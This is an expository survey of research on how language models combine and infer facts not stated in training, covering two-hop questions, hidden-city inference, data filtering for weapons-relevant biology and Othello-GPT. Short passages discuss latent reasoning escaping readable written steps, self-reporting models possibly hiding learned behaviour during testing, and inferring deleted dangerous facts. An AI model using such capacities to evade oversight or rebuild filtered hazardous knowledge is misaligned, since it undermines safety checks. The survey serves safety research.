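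The problem lay in what the upper layers had learned. When the network answers a single-fact question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers have found the answer, Showing, by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that internal representation into an output. The researchers tested this by fitting a linear map (a fixed matrix) from the state at layer 5 to the state at the last layer. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts, so the upper layers were doing little more than converting the format. In a two-hop question, however, the network doesn't identify Hay until layer 5, so the upper layers have to find the birthplace themselves. They can do this for practised facts because the two-hop examples trained them to. For unpractised facts, they were trained only on cases where the lower layers had already found the answer.

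The looped network avoids this by using the same four layers twice. What those layers learned about Hay's birthplace is available again on the second pass, which takes as input the internal representation of Hay that the first pass produced. This requires the representation to resemble the one the layers get when they read Hay's name, and training made the two more similar. Their cosine similarity was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a looped network scored 79% on the IO split and 66% on OO, so looping also works outside the toy world, but less well.

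This pattern fits the results with invented facts. The model had some success when the first fact was Nadia's favourite language, which was unpractised, and the second was the creator of Scala, a real fact that had probably appeared in many combinations in its original training. That case resembles the OI split. The couples and birthplaces resemble the OO split, and the models failed on them. If this comparison is right, models should also fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one. Balesni and colleagues did not test that order, so their finding that models succeed "when one fact is natural" may hold only when the natural fact comes second.

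The account does not explain everything. When they trained the birthplaces into higher layers than the marriages, where a second step could use them, the model still couldn't combine the two facts. Apparently the model has to represent the bridge entity in the right form, as well as in an early enough layer. Balesni and colleagues had guessed as much: learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches the network to output "Hay", and an internal state that is good for producing a name may be bad for looking up facts about that person.

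Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found direct evidence for this guess. Shi fine-tuned models on altered facts about real entities, for example that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new fact 97–100% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of questions that required combining it with another fact, such as who is the head of state of that person's country of citizenship. Many of the wrong answers were "Japan", the bridge between the two facts. The models' internal state for the phrase describing the person's country still mostly resembled their state for the old country rather than for Japan. When Shi replaced only that state with the one the original model had on reading the new entity's name, accuracy in one model roughly doubled, to about 55%.

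Shi then built the correction into training by adding a loss term that pulls the two states together. On the test with fictional people and real things, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when the question named the real thing, so 49% is most of what was possible.

Shi concludes that the model's reasoning is intact and only its storage of the new fact is faulty. That seems right for these tests, in which the model had already learned the second fact in its original training. It is also consistent with the eight-layer study, where the network represented the bridge correctly but failed because it had never practised the second fact. A model can fail a two-hop question at either step, and may well fail at both when both facts are invented.

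### How much practice the repair needs

The looped network was trained on many two-hop examples, 7.2 for every practised fact. Zhang and Chen trained a looped network on two or four such examples per fact and tested it on entities that had never served as a bridge in training. It answered at most 1.2% of the questions correctly. An ordinary eight-layer network did no better.

The researchers got much better results with a design called Baton. Between the two passes, it converts the bridge entity into the vector the network uses when it reads that entity's name as input. Two of its three versions answered nearly all the questions, but only when the researchers trained them to predict only the answer. Most controlled studies of this kind train that way, whereas language models learn to predict every token, including tokens nobody could predict. For example, the word after "the mother of Anna's"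 might be "birthplace", "employer" or any other relation.

When Zhang and Chen trained the same designs on every token, one of the two successful versions dropped to zero. The other peaked at 78% on average, then declined to 49% with further training. By the end it still recalled every fact, and in nearly all runs it still found the right bridge for most questions, but it had lost the ability to use the bridge in the second step. They traced part of the decline to the unpredictable tokens inside two-hop sentences, but don't know how those tokens cause it. These are tiny networks trained on sentences from a single template, so the result may not carry over to large models, but it does mean that the looped design can't yet be relied on to fix the problem in them.

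### The reversal curse

Joining facts often requires using one of them in reverse. If a harbour log records only that the *Marta* docked at Port Ellery on 3 May, finding out which ship Dr Falk arrived on means going from the port to the ship. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. A model that had learned that Russ's spouse is Hay might be unable to answer when asked whose spouse Hay is.

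According to Balesni and colleagues, this failure is not a side effect of fine-tuning, as the failures with invented couples could be. They cite another study that found the same failure in models pretrained on natural data. In their own experiments, they were careful to put facts in the logical order whenever two appeared in one document.

Later evidence suggests that models can reverse relations, but unreliably. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) taught models relations between made-up items and then asked about relations that the training data had not stated. They tested symmetry (if a equals b, then b equals a) and transitivity (if a < b and b < c, then a < c). The models mostly did better than chance. Their answers were inconsistent from one query to the next, but the right answer emerged when the researchers asked the question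 in several ways. However, equality is about the easiest relation to reverse, and the researchers trained only the vectors for the new items, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training has overcome the reversal curse.

### False inferences from the same mechanism

Models also join unrelated facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models on facts about fictitious people. In one version, the training data listed where everyone lived but the language of only one person in five. The models had to infer the rest, for example that Raul speaks French because he lives in Paris. In other versions, the researchers arbitrarily paired categories such as countries and programming languages, so that everyone from a given country coded in Java.

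The measure of success was the average rank of the intended answer among ten candidates, with 0 for first place. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average was between 0 and 0.13 in every model. For the arbitrary pairs, it was usually higher but often still low. For countries and programming languages, for instance, it was 0.15 for OLMo-7B and 0.19 for Gemma-2-9B. As few as four examples per pair were enough for a model to learn the association and apply it to new people.

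The effect varies across models and tasks. Only five of the ten candidates were answers of the right kind, so a model that knew to name a programming language but not which one would average a rank of 2. Qwen-2-7B averaged 3.63 on that task, which is no evidence that it learned the association. When the researchers paired real cities with the wrong languages, such as Paris with Japanese, two of the five models did no better than guessing among answers of the right kind, probably because knowledge from their original training interfered.

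The inference about Java was a reasonable induction from the invented data, since every person in the training data whose programming language was given fitted the pattern. Huang and colleagues call it a hallucination, and it would be a bad inference in the real world. The model had no reason to treat the link between country and programming language differently from the link between city and spoken language. The researchers trace this to gradient descent, the standard training method. They proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, gradient descent favours solutions in which people who share a fact also share whatever goes with it, over solutions that store each person separately. This inductive bias doesn't depend on whether one fact causes the other. It also lets a model infer that Raul speaks French, so training it away would probably prevent valid inferences too.

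Swanson's chains have the same problem, since a shared intermediate topic may not indicate a real connection. People can reject a bad link after reading the papers, but when a model makes the link during training, it leaves no trace for anyone to check.

### What changes when the model can write out its steps

Written steps remove most of the difficulty, because a model that has written "Hay" only has to answer a single-fact question about where Hay was born. It no longer needs the birthplace in its upper layers or a bridge in the right internal form. That is why the models in the invented-couples experiment, with the same weights and facts, could answer with written steps but not without them.

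The models needed practice at writing out the steps. When Balesni and colleagues left worked examples out of the training data, Llama 3 8B became much worse at two-hop questions, even when it wrote out its reasoning. How the facts are grouped in training still matters. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained models on Wikipedia articles and then had them write out the relevant articles from memory before answering. When related articles shared a training sequence, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered up to 69% of the questions correctly on one benchmark, compared with 57% when each article had its own sequence.

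Putting the facts in the prompt also helps, even without written steps. The three models that joined two facts from memory 37–64% of the time in Detkov and colleagues' tests did so 100% of the time when the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with decoys. Accuracy fell on longer chains, and the best of the three scored 29% at six hops. Scale doesn't automatically produce this skill. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter transformers on a trillion tokens, then gave them a prompt with three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The models were right about 50% of the time when asked for a birth year that took two steps to find, compared with 33% for guessing. They had been trained only on next-token prediction on general text, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of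 such reasoning early in training.

Whether a model has to write out its reasoning matters for AI safety. If it had to do so to combine even two facts, people could read its plans before it carried them out. The failures with invented couples suggested that models do have to, but Balesni and colleagues warn against relying on those failures, and the later results on real facts support that warning. Written reasoning also weakens the case for making a model safe by deleting a dangerous fact from its training data, because a model that can't join the remaining pieces internally may still join them in writing.

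For discovery, though, written steps don't solve Swanson's problem of knowing which two literatures to join, because they start from a question.

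## An unnamed city identified from a list of distances

A two-hop question joins two facts that documents state. Data can also imply a fact that no document comes close to stating, if many records each carry a little information about it. One flip reveals almost nothing about whether a coin is fair, but a thousand flips are usually enough to tell. The coin's bias is a latent variable, an unstated quantity that explains many observations. Training a model on the flips favors inferring the bias, even if nobody asks about it, because the bias helps predict the next flip.

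Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning and built five tasks to test for it.

### One hidden quantity, two kinds of text

Each task starts with a latent variable z. One procedure, φ_T, uses z to generate training documents, and another, φ_E, uses z to generate test questions:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Q ~ φ_E(z)

The questions differ in form from the documents, so a model can't answer them by repeating something it has read. At test time, it is given none of the documents and can't write out its reasoning. If it answers correctly more often than its general tendencies would explain, it must have extracted z from the documents during training.

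| Task | Hidden quantity z | One training record | One test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads 70% of the time | One flip of KLS came up heads | Is KLS more likely to land heads or tails? |
| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | Write a definition of f |
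| Mixture of functions | Every record uses either x − 1 or 3x | 76 → 75, 45 → 44, −19 → −20 | Which functions could have produced these outputs? |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is the value of X2? |

### Five hidden cities

For the locations task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 records, each giving either the distance or the compass direction between two places. They compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 km away so that no record could reveal the city by naming a neighbour. The distance and direction questions each had five phrasings, which made 5,000 records per hidden city, and comparisons among the hidden cities added another 45 for each. The researchers also shifted each distance by a random amount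 of up to 200 km, converted about half of them to miles and rounded them all to the nearest hundred, because the model might otherwise have recognised a distance it had memorised in its original training.

Distances like these are enough to identify a city. All the points at a given distance from Sydney form a circle on the globe. Paris is about 16,960 km from Sydney and 11,650 km from Santiago, and those two circles cross only at Paris and at a spot in the Atlantic west of the Outer Hebrides. Nairobi is 6,480 km from Paris but about 7,770 km from the spot in the Atlantic, so a third distance, to Nairobi, is enough to tell them apart.

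The general rule is simplest with each place written as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the Earth. If **a** is a known city, **x** the hidden one, d the distance between them and R the Earth's radius, then

**a** · **x** = cos(d / R)

Each distance gives one linear equation, so three known cities give three equations for the three coordinates of **x**. These have a single solution unless the known cities all lie on one great circle. Because the distances contain random errors, three records are too few in practice, and the city's location has to be inferred by induction rather than deduced. But errors in different records mostly cancel out, and a standard statistical fit to 500 distances would place the hidden city to within roughly 10 km. The records imply that City 50337 is Paris, although no record stated this and only the experimenters knew it.

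Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, with new labels for each. When they asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time, not counting refusals. The models also did well on multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options were other cities in the same country. They had never trained on a question about food, but when they had to pick a food common in the hidden city over four from nearby countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

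To answer the food question, the model must join two facts, the label's meaning and a fact about the place. Models failed to do this with invented couples and their birthplaces. But here the second fact was an old one that the model had probably seen in many forms, and the experiments on joining facts worked best when the new fact came first and the old one second.

The models were much less precise than the data allowed. Their predicted distances to new far-off cities were wrong by 283 km on average, which is more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. All five hidden cities are among the most famous in their part of the world, so a model with only a rough location could often name the right city by picking the best-known one nearby. The instructions in every record also identified the labels as real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. Even so, the model had to infer the rough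 location from the records, since nothing else distinguished City 50337 from the other labels.

### Coins, functions and parities

In the coin task, each record depended on a single flip, and the hardest question was whether a coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. Suppose the model answers 80% when the observed share is above 75%, and 70% otherwise. After n flips, that share has a standard deviation of about √(0.75 × 0.25 / n). With 122 flips this is 3.9 percentage points, so 70% and 80% are each 1.28 standard deviations from 75%, and the observed share will fall on the wrong side of 75% about 10% of the time. The model therefore needs at least 122 flips to be right 90% of the time.

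Every model preferred the answer 80%, whichever coin it had trained on. But models trained on an 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. The models had learned the difference but couldn't report it properly. All the models trained on an 80% coin also exaggerated its bias, predicting the favoured side with a probability above 90%, and the researchers don't know why.

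The function task used 19 simple rules, each under a random six-letter name. GPT-3.5 could write correct definitions for most of them but struggled with rules that combined two operations, such as 3x + 2. These rules may be common in the model's original training data, so the researchers ran another version with larger constants. The model did well even on x + 883, which can't be a familiar rule. It could also give an input that would produce a stated output, though it had only seen inputs come first. Models with the reversal curse can't reverse arbitrary pairs of names in this way. The researchers suggest that a rule is easier to reverse because the model already knows how to invert simple functions.

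The mixture task removed the names. Each record gave three inputs and their outputs from one of two functions, and nothing indicated that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they scored poorly, though above the baseline, at picking the two functions from a list of five. A label like "City 50337" apparently gives the model a name to associate with what it learns, and most real data has no such label.

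Parity is known to be hard for learning algorithms. If A + B + C + D is odd, A could still be 0 or 1, and only combining several such records can determine which. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, and Meta's Llama 3 produced similar results. However, some records were easier because the researchers drew the variables with replacement. For example, A + A + B + B + C has the same parity as C, and about 6% of the sums reduce to a single variable this way.

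### Ruling out lucky habits

A model might often answer "x + 14" whatever its training data contained, and sometimes be right by accident. For most of the tests, the researchers therefore measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different label. This shuffled-prompt baseline is 1 in 19 for a model that names one of the 19 functions at random. For the multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the model's scores before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines overall on all five tasks, though they failed some individual tests. For instance, GPT-3.5 couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-4 could.

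GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both models took. On three of them, it was no better at predicting the training records, so its gain there came from making better use of what it had learned. This suggests the ability grows with scale, but OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

The researchers also put up to 200 records in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't been fine-tuned and asked it the same questions. This essentially failed for cities, coins and parities, and worked less well than fine-tuning for functions. Going from 10 records to 200 made little difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because the researchers had chosen tasks that suited fine-tuning and didn't let the model reason in writing. Even so, the fine-tuned models probably worked out the city during training, because a model that can't identify Paris with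 the records in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them when asked.

### How training finds the city

It would be natural to imagine the network doing something like the geometry above. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found something simpler when they repeated the city and function tasks on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. They used a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves a layer's original weights W alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, alongside them:

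h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, and α is a fixed scale. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the addition can push the output. Wang and colleagues set r to 64, so training could have produced a complicated adjustment that depended heavily on the input.

The researchers compared what the LoRA addition contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. The contributions nearly all lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or −1. In effect, training had produced a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to a network's internal state to change its behaviour. The researchers then discarded LoRA and trained a single vector directly, adding it only where the label appeared in the city and function tasks. The model did as well or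 better on the test questions.

Their explanation is that the original model already represents Paris and has machinery that uses this representation to estimate distances, name the country and list the local dishes. Fine-tuning only has to find a vector that makes "City 50337" trigger the same machinery. Such a vector improves the model's predictions on every distance record, so gradient descent moves towards it. The model can then answer questions about food without further training.

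Some of the evidence doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the vector simply turns the label into the city. Such a vector should resemble the difference between the model's internal state for "London" and its state for London's label. Adding that difference does work in the early layers, but the vectors that training finds look almost nothing like it, and repeating the training from a different random start gives a different vector again. The ability also depended heavily on which layers were trained. When the researchers applied LoRA to every layer, as is usual, the model scored close to zero on the test questions for cities and functions. Training a single layer worked better, probably because it left less room to memorise the records, but for Tokyo it worked only in a few of the middle layers.

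If this account is right, the model identifies the hidden quantity by matching it to a concept it already has. If the researchers had hidden a random point in the Pacific, a model might have learned to predict distances from it but would have had no name for it. This limits what the experiment implies about discoveries that need a new concept. The function x + 883 suggests that the limit isn't strict, since a model can presumably build a rule it has never seen from familiar parts.

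### Models that describe their own training

The hidden information can also be a fact about the model itself. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, another to write code with security flaws, and a third to get people to use a particular word without using it first itself. None of the models was trained on descriptions of its own behaviour. The researchers then asked them questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

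The gambling model described itself correctly every time, and the coding model did so 85% of the time. The word-game model identified its secret word in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". These models were trained using rank-1 LoRA on a single layer, which can change that layer's output along only one direction. Rank-32 LoRA on every layer was no better for gambling or code and only somewhat better for the word game.

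The researchers call this behavioural self-awareness, which may overstate it. A vector that makes a model choose gambles may make risk-related words more likely everywhere, including in the model's answers about itself, without any self-examination. The vectors were also specific to each task. When the researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on gambling and one on code, the two sets of vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and vectors from one task produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10–22% of the time.

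A single push towards one concept is a less obvious explanation for the results in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). The paper trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose between flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could report these weights accurately, and practice at reporting made them more accurate, even about choices that fine-tuning hadn't taught them. A random set of weights has no everyday name like "cautious", so the models must have picked up something more detailed than a general tendency.

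This could help people find out what a model has learned from its data. It could also help a model that has learned something undesirable to hide it during testing, the risk that worries Bozoukov and colleagues.

### Reasoning back to an explanation

Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it probably rained. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can explain new observations with facts from earlier training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, without any examples of the behavior described. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

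The researchers then gave the models a conversation in which the assistant's replies showed one of the habits, and asked for the assistant's name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It already did so 49% of the time without any replies, so the German replies strengthened an existing tendency. GPT-4o didn't identify the other two chatbots, and replies with words that began with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

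In another experiment, the observations came from training too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. The version already trained on text about Axolotl reached a share of one half after four rounds, while a version without that training took all seven. For the first five rounds, the Axolotl-trained version also called itself Axolotl more often than at the start, but this faded as training went on.

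The evidence for abduction is thin, because the first experiment had one success out of three and the effect in the second was temporary. Even the successes may not have required inference. Imran and colleagues point out that training could store the name "Pangolin" close to the idea of answering in German, so that German text brings up the name by association. Only a model that reasons through the description should be able to answer a question like "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?", and they didn't test that.

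### Whether it happens in ordinary pretraining

For all of these experiments, researchers built datasets around the facts they wanted to test. In ordinary training text, the evidence for any such fact is scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues expected this to make the inference harder, though they thought the greater variety of text might help.

Researchers can find this out by studying grammar, because ordinary text contains plenty of evidence about grammatical rules but seldom states them. In an earlier study, researchers deleted every sentence that contained a given construction from the training data and found that models still learned it, so other sentences must have supplied the evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those sentences for 15 grammatical constructions.

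They trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, each starting from different random weights. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule, such as one about patients who "didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence with "itself". They then estimated how much each training sentence had contributed to the model's preference for the correct version. Retraining the model once for every sentence would be impossible, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

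effect of removing sentence i ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ measures how the loss on sentence i changes as the weights change, q is the same gradient for the loss on the test pairs, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A sentence scores high if the weight changes that help the model predict it also help with the construction.

For each construction, the researchers set aside all sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They deleted these sentences and retrained from scratch. As a control, they deleted 60,000 other sentences of similar length and with similarly common words. For all 15 constructions and all five models, deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the control sentences did. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage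 points, with a median of about 12.

Deleting the indirect evidence for one construction lowered scores by a median of 11.4 points on that construction and 0.3 points on the others. The deleted sentences tended to share part of the construction's structure. One that helped with the patients, for instance, was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause. For the five constructions common enough to allow the comparison, deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the construction lowered scores less than deleting the indirect evidence did.

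So models pick up unstated regularities from scattered evidence in ordinary text. But the study has weak points. It used hand-written rules to identify sentences containing a construction, and nobody checked by hand how many the rules missed. The largest losses were mostly on constructions that the models had barely learned in the first place. The models had only 67 million parameters, and the test sentences came from templates. A rule of grammar also leaves traces in a huge number of sentences, whereas a particular fact about the world may leave only a few.

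Two studies of facts suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model on facts in Persian after removing from its training data the Persian sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a person and their birthplace. The model still got many of the facts right, including some that it got wrong in English and so probably hadn't transferred from English. In *Under the Influence* (2026), removing the text that supported a set of facts lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points for models trained on Wikipedia and 3.7 for models trained on another corpus.

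These models may have inferred the missing facts, but there are simpler explanations. Some of the facts may have stayed in the training data, because a filter that looks for a person's name and birthplace in the same sentence will miss a sentence that begins "She was born in". *Under the Influence* also used multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by elimination or by guessing what is typical.

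### Deleting dangerous facts from training data

Treutlein and colleagues worried that a model could infer a dangerous fact even after a developer had deleted every document that stated it. For example, a filter that looked for the statement "City 50337 is Paris" would find nothing to remove from the 25,225 records. This worry matters in practice because most leading developers now do at least basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

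In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a large public test of such filtering. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, or 8–9% of the total. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which let the harmless ones back in.

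The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about the deleted topics, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering was also harder to reverse than previous methods, which tried to suppress knowledge after training and could usually be undone with a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, although O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still not very much in absolute terms. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning even harder by also adjusting the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting unwanted text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, theirs needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone.

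Neither kind of resistance shows what a model can infer from the remaining text. The main experiments in *Deep Ignorance* didn't test that separately, but they provide some indirect evidence. If the remaining text had implied the answers and the models had been able to infer them, the scores should have been above chance. At this size and without written reasoning, the models apparently couldn't recover most of the deleted facts.

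The breadth of the filter probably explains much of this result. It removed whole documents based on their vocabulary, which would have removed much of the indirect evidence along with the direct statements. The Persian study showed a similar effect on a small scale. Accuracy fell further when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact, while removing a similar amount of random text made almost no difference. Broad filtering is so far safer than deleting individual statements, but it also removes more harmless knowledge from the model. No list of terms will catch evidence that looks unrelated to the topic, like a table of distances.

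The result may not hold for stronger models either. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at using indirect evidence, and the filtered models were smaller and less capable than the leading models of the time. The filtered models could also use the deleted information when the prompt supplied it, so a model with a search tool may not need to infer it in training. A direct test of filtering would delete a harmless fact, leave the evidence for it in place, and measure how often models of increasing size recover it, with and without written reasoning.

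## An Othello board rebuilt from lists of moves

The model that identified City 50337 already had a concept of Paris, so it only had to learn from the distance records which label referred to it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on a network with no prior concepts. They trained the network, Othello-GPT, from random weights using only lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of a board. Othello-GPT has since become a standard test case for whether prediction alone can produce a world model. A world model is an internal representation of the state or rules of whatever produced the data, and the network uses it to make predictions.

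### What three moves imply

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the square is empty and the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move skips a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

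In Li and colleagues' notation, letters are rows and numbers are columns. Suppose a game opens with C5, C6, D6:

| Move | Disc that flips | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| Black C5 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 |
| White C6 | D5 | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| Black D6 | D5 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |

Each move in the list "C5, C6, D6" flips the disc on D5, which goes from white to black, back to white and then to black again. The list doesn't include D5 or any colours. It also doesn't include White's legal next moves, which are only C4 and E6 out of 57 empty squares.

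Anyone who knows the rules can deduce the board from the list of moves. But the rules aren't in the data either, so a learner has to infer them by induction from which moves occur in which games.

As in the murder mystery, a model can lower its loss by working out what the text doesn't state. If White picks a legal move at random, a model that has worked out the board has a loss of one bit, compared with 5.8 bits for a model that tracks only which squares are empty.

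### Training on random games

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

They then gave each network positions from new games and checked whether the move it rated most likely was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

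To rule out memorisation, the researchers generated another 20 million random games but left out every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%. The researchers point out that some boards in the withheld games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only lists of moves, and none of the withheld lists were in its training data.

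Skipped turns are a harder test, because the list doesn't mark them. When a turn is skipped, the same player moves twice in a row, and a network that just alternated between the players would get every colour wrong from then on. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested the original random-game network on 1,000 new games. Its top choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those after a skipped turn, so it apparently detects most skipped turns.

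### Reading the board with a probe

These scores show that the network predicts legal moves, but not how it does so. Li and colleagues trained probes to read its internal state after each move and classify every square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would misclassify 47% of squares. At the best layer of the network trained on random games, a two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% at that layer of an untrained network.

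The untrained network is an important comparison because even random weights pass on some information about which moves occurred, and a probe with enough capacity might itself calculate part of the board from that information. Training accounts for the difference between 26.2% and 1.7%.

The researchers could train and score the probes because a short program that applies the rules gives the correct board after every move. Any Othello player could also work it out by replaying the game. As in most such experiments, the answer doesn't appear in the training data, but it isn't new knowledge.

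### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but the network might not use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probe result to finding a grid of two kinds of seeds that exactly matches an ongoing Othello game. The match could hardly be a coincidence, but it wouldn't prove that whoever calls out the moves is consulting the seeds. A better test is to swap one seed and see whether the moves called out change.

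Li and colleagues did the equivalent inside the network:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and used the probe to read the board from its internal state after the last move.
2. They picked one square and a new colour for it. In the opening above, they might have changed D5 from black to white.
3. At one of the middle layers, they adjusted the internal state in small steps until the probe read the edited board. Each step was x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the internal state, L is the probe's loss on the edited board and α is the step size. The weights of the network and the probe stayed fixed.
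4. They ran the next layer and repeated the adjustment, and so on up to the last layer. Otherwise the network would have partly undone the edit, because later layers also draw on the internal states for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board.
5. They compared the moves the network now rated most likely with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

If D5 were white, White would have six legal moves instead of two, because B5, D3, D7 and F5 would trap a black disc against it. Nobody trained the probe on which moves are legal, so the edit cannot directly make B5 more likely. If B5 becomes likely, the rest of the network must have derived from the edited board that the move is legal.

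Across 1,000 such edits, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, counting both legal moves the network missed and illegal ones it included. Without the edits, they averaged 2.68 mistakes when scored against the same boards. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the predictions averaged 0.06 mistakes with the edits and 2.59 without. The network can't have learned what usually follows such a board, because no training game could have contained one.

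*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a game in which probing and editing give opposite results. The game keeps Othello's rule about trapping discs but removes the flipping. Every game then fills in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. A probe could read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but none of the three editing methods tested had much effect. On a scale from −1, where predictions fit the original board, to +1, where they fit the edited one, every method scored −0.93 or lower. The same methods all scored above +0.8 in standard Othello.

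The likely reason is that the network never had to represent a disc's colour separately from its square. The researchers also tried a version that kept the flipping but let players place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. Flips became rarer, and only one of the three methods still worked well. The network seems to represent the board in an editable form only to the extent that good prediction requires it.

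### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activations. These probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels were the problem. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". This raised the share of squares that a linear probe classified correctly from at most 75% to 99.6%.

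The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves has to track which discs belong to the player about to move ("mine") and which to the opponent ("yours"), but it doesn't need their colours. To recover the colours, a probe must also take into account whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A weighted sum can't compute that combination, but Li and colleagues' two-layer probe can, which is why it succeeded. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that draw information only from every other move, and so collect one player's moves.

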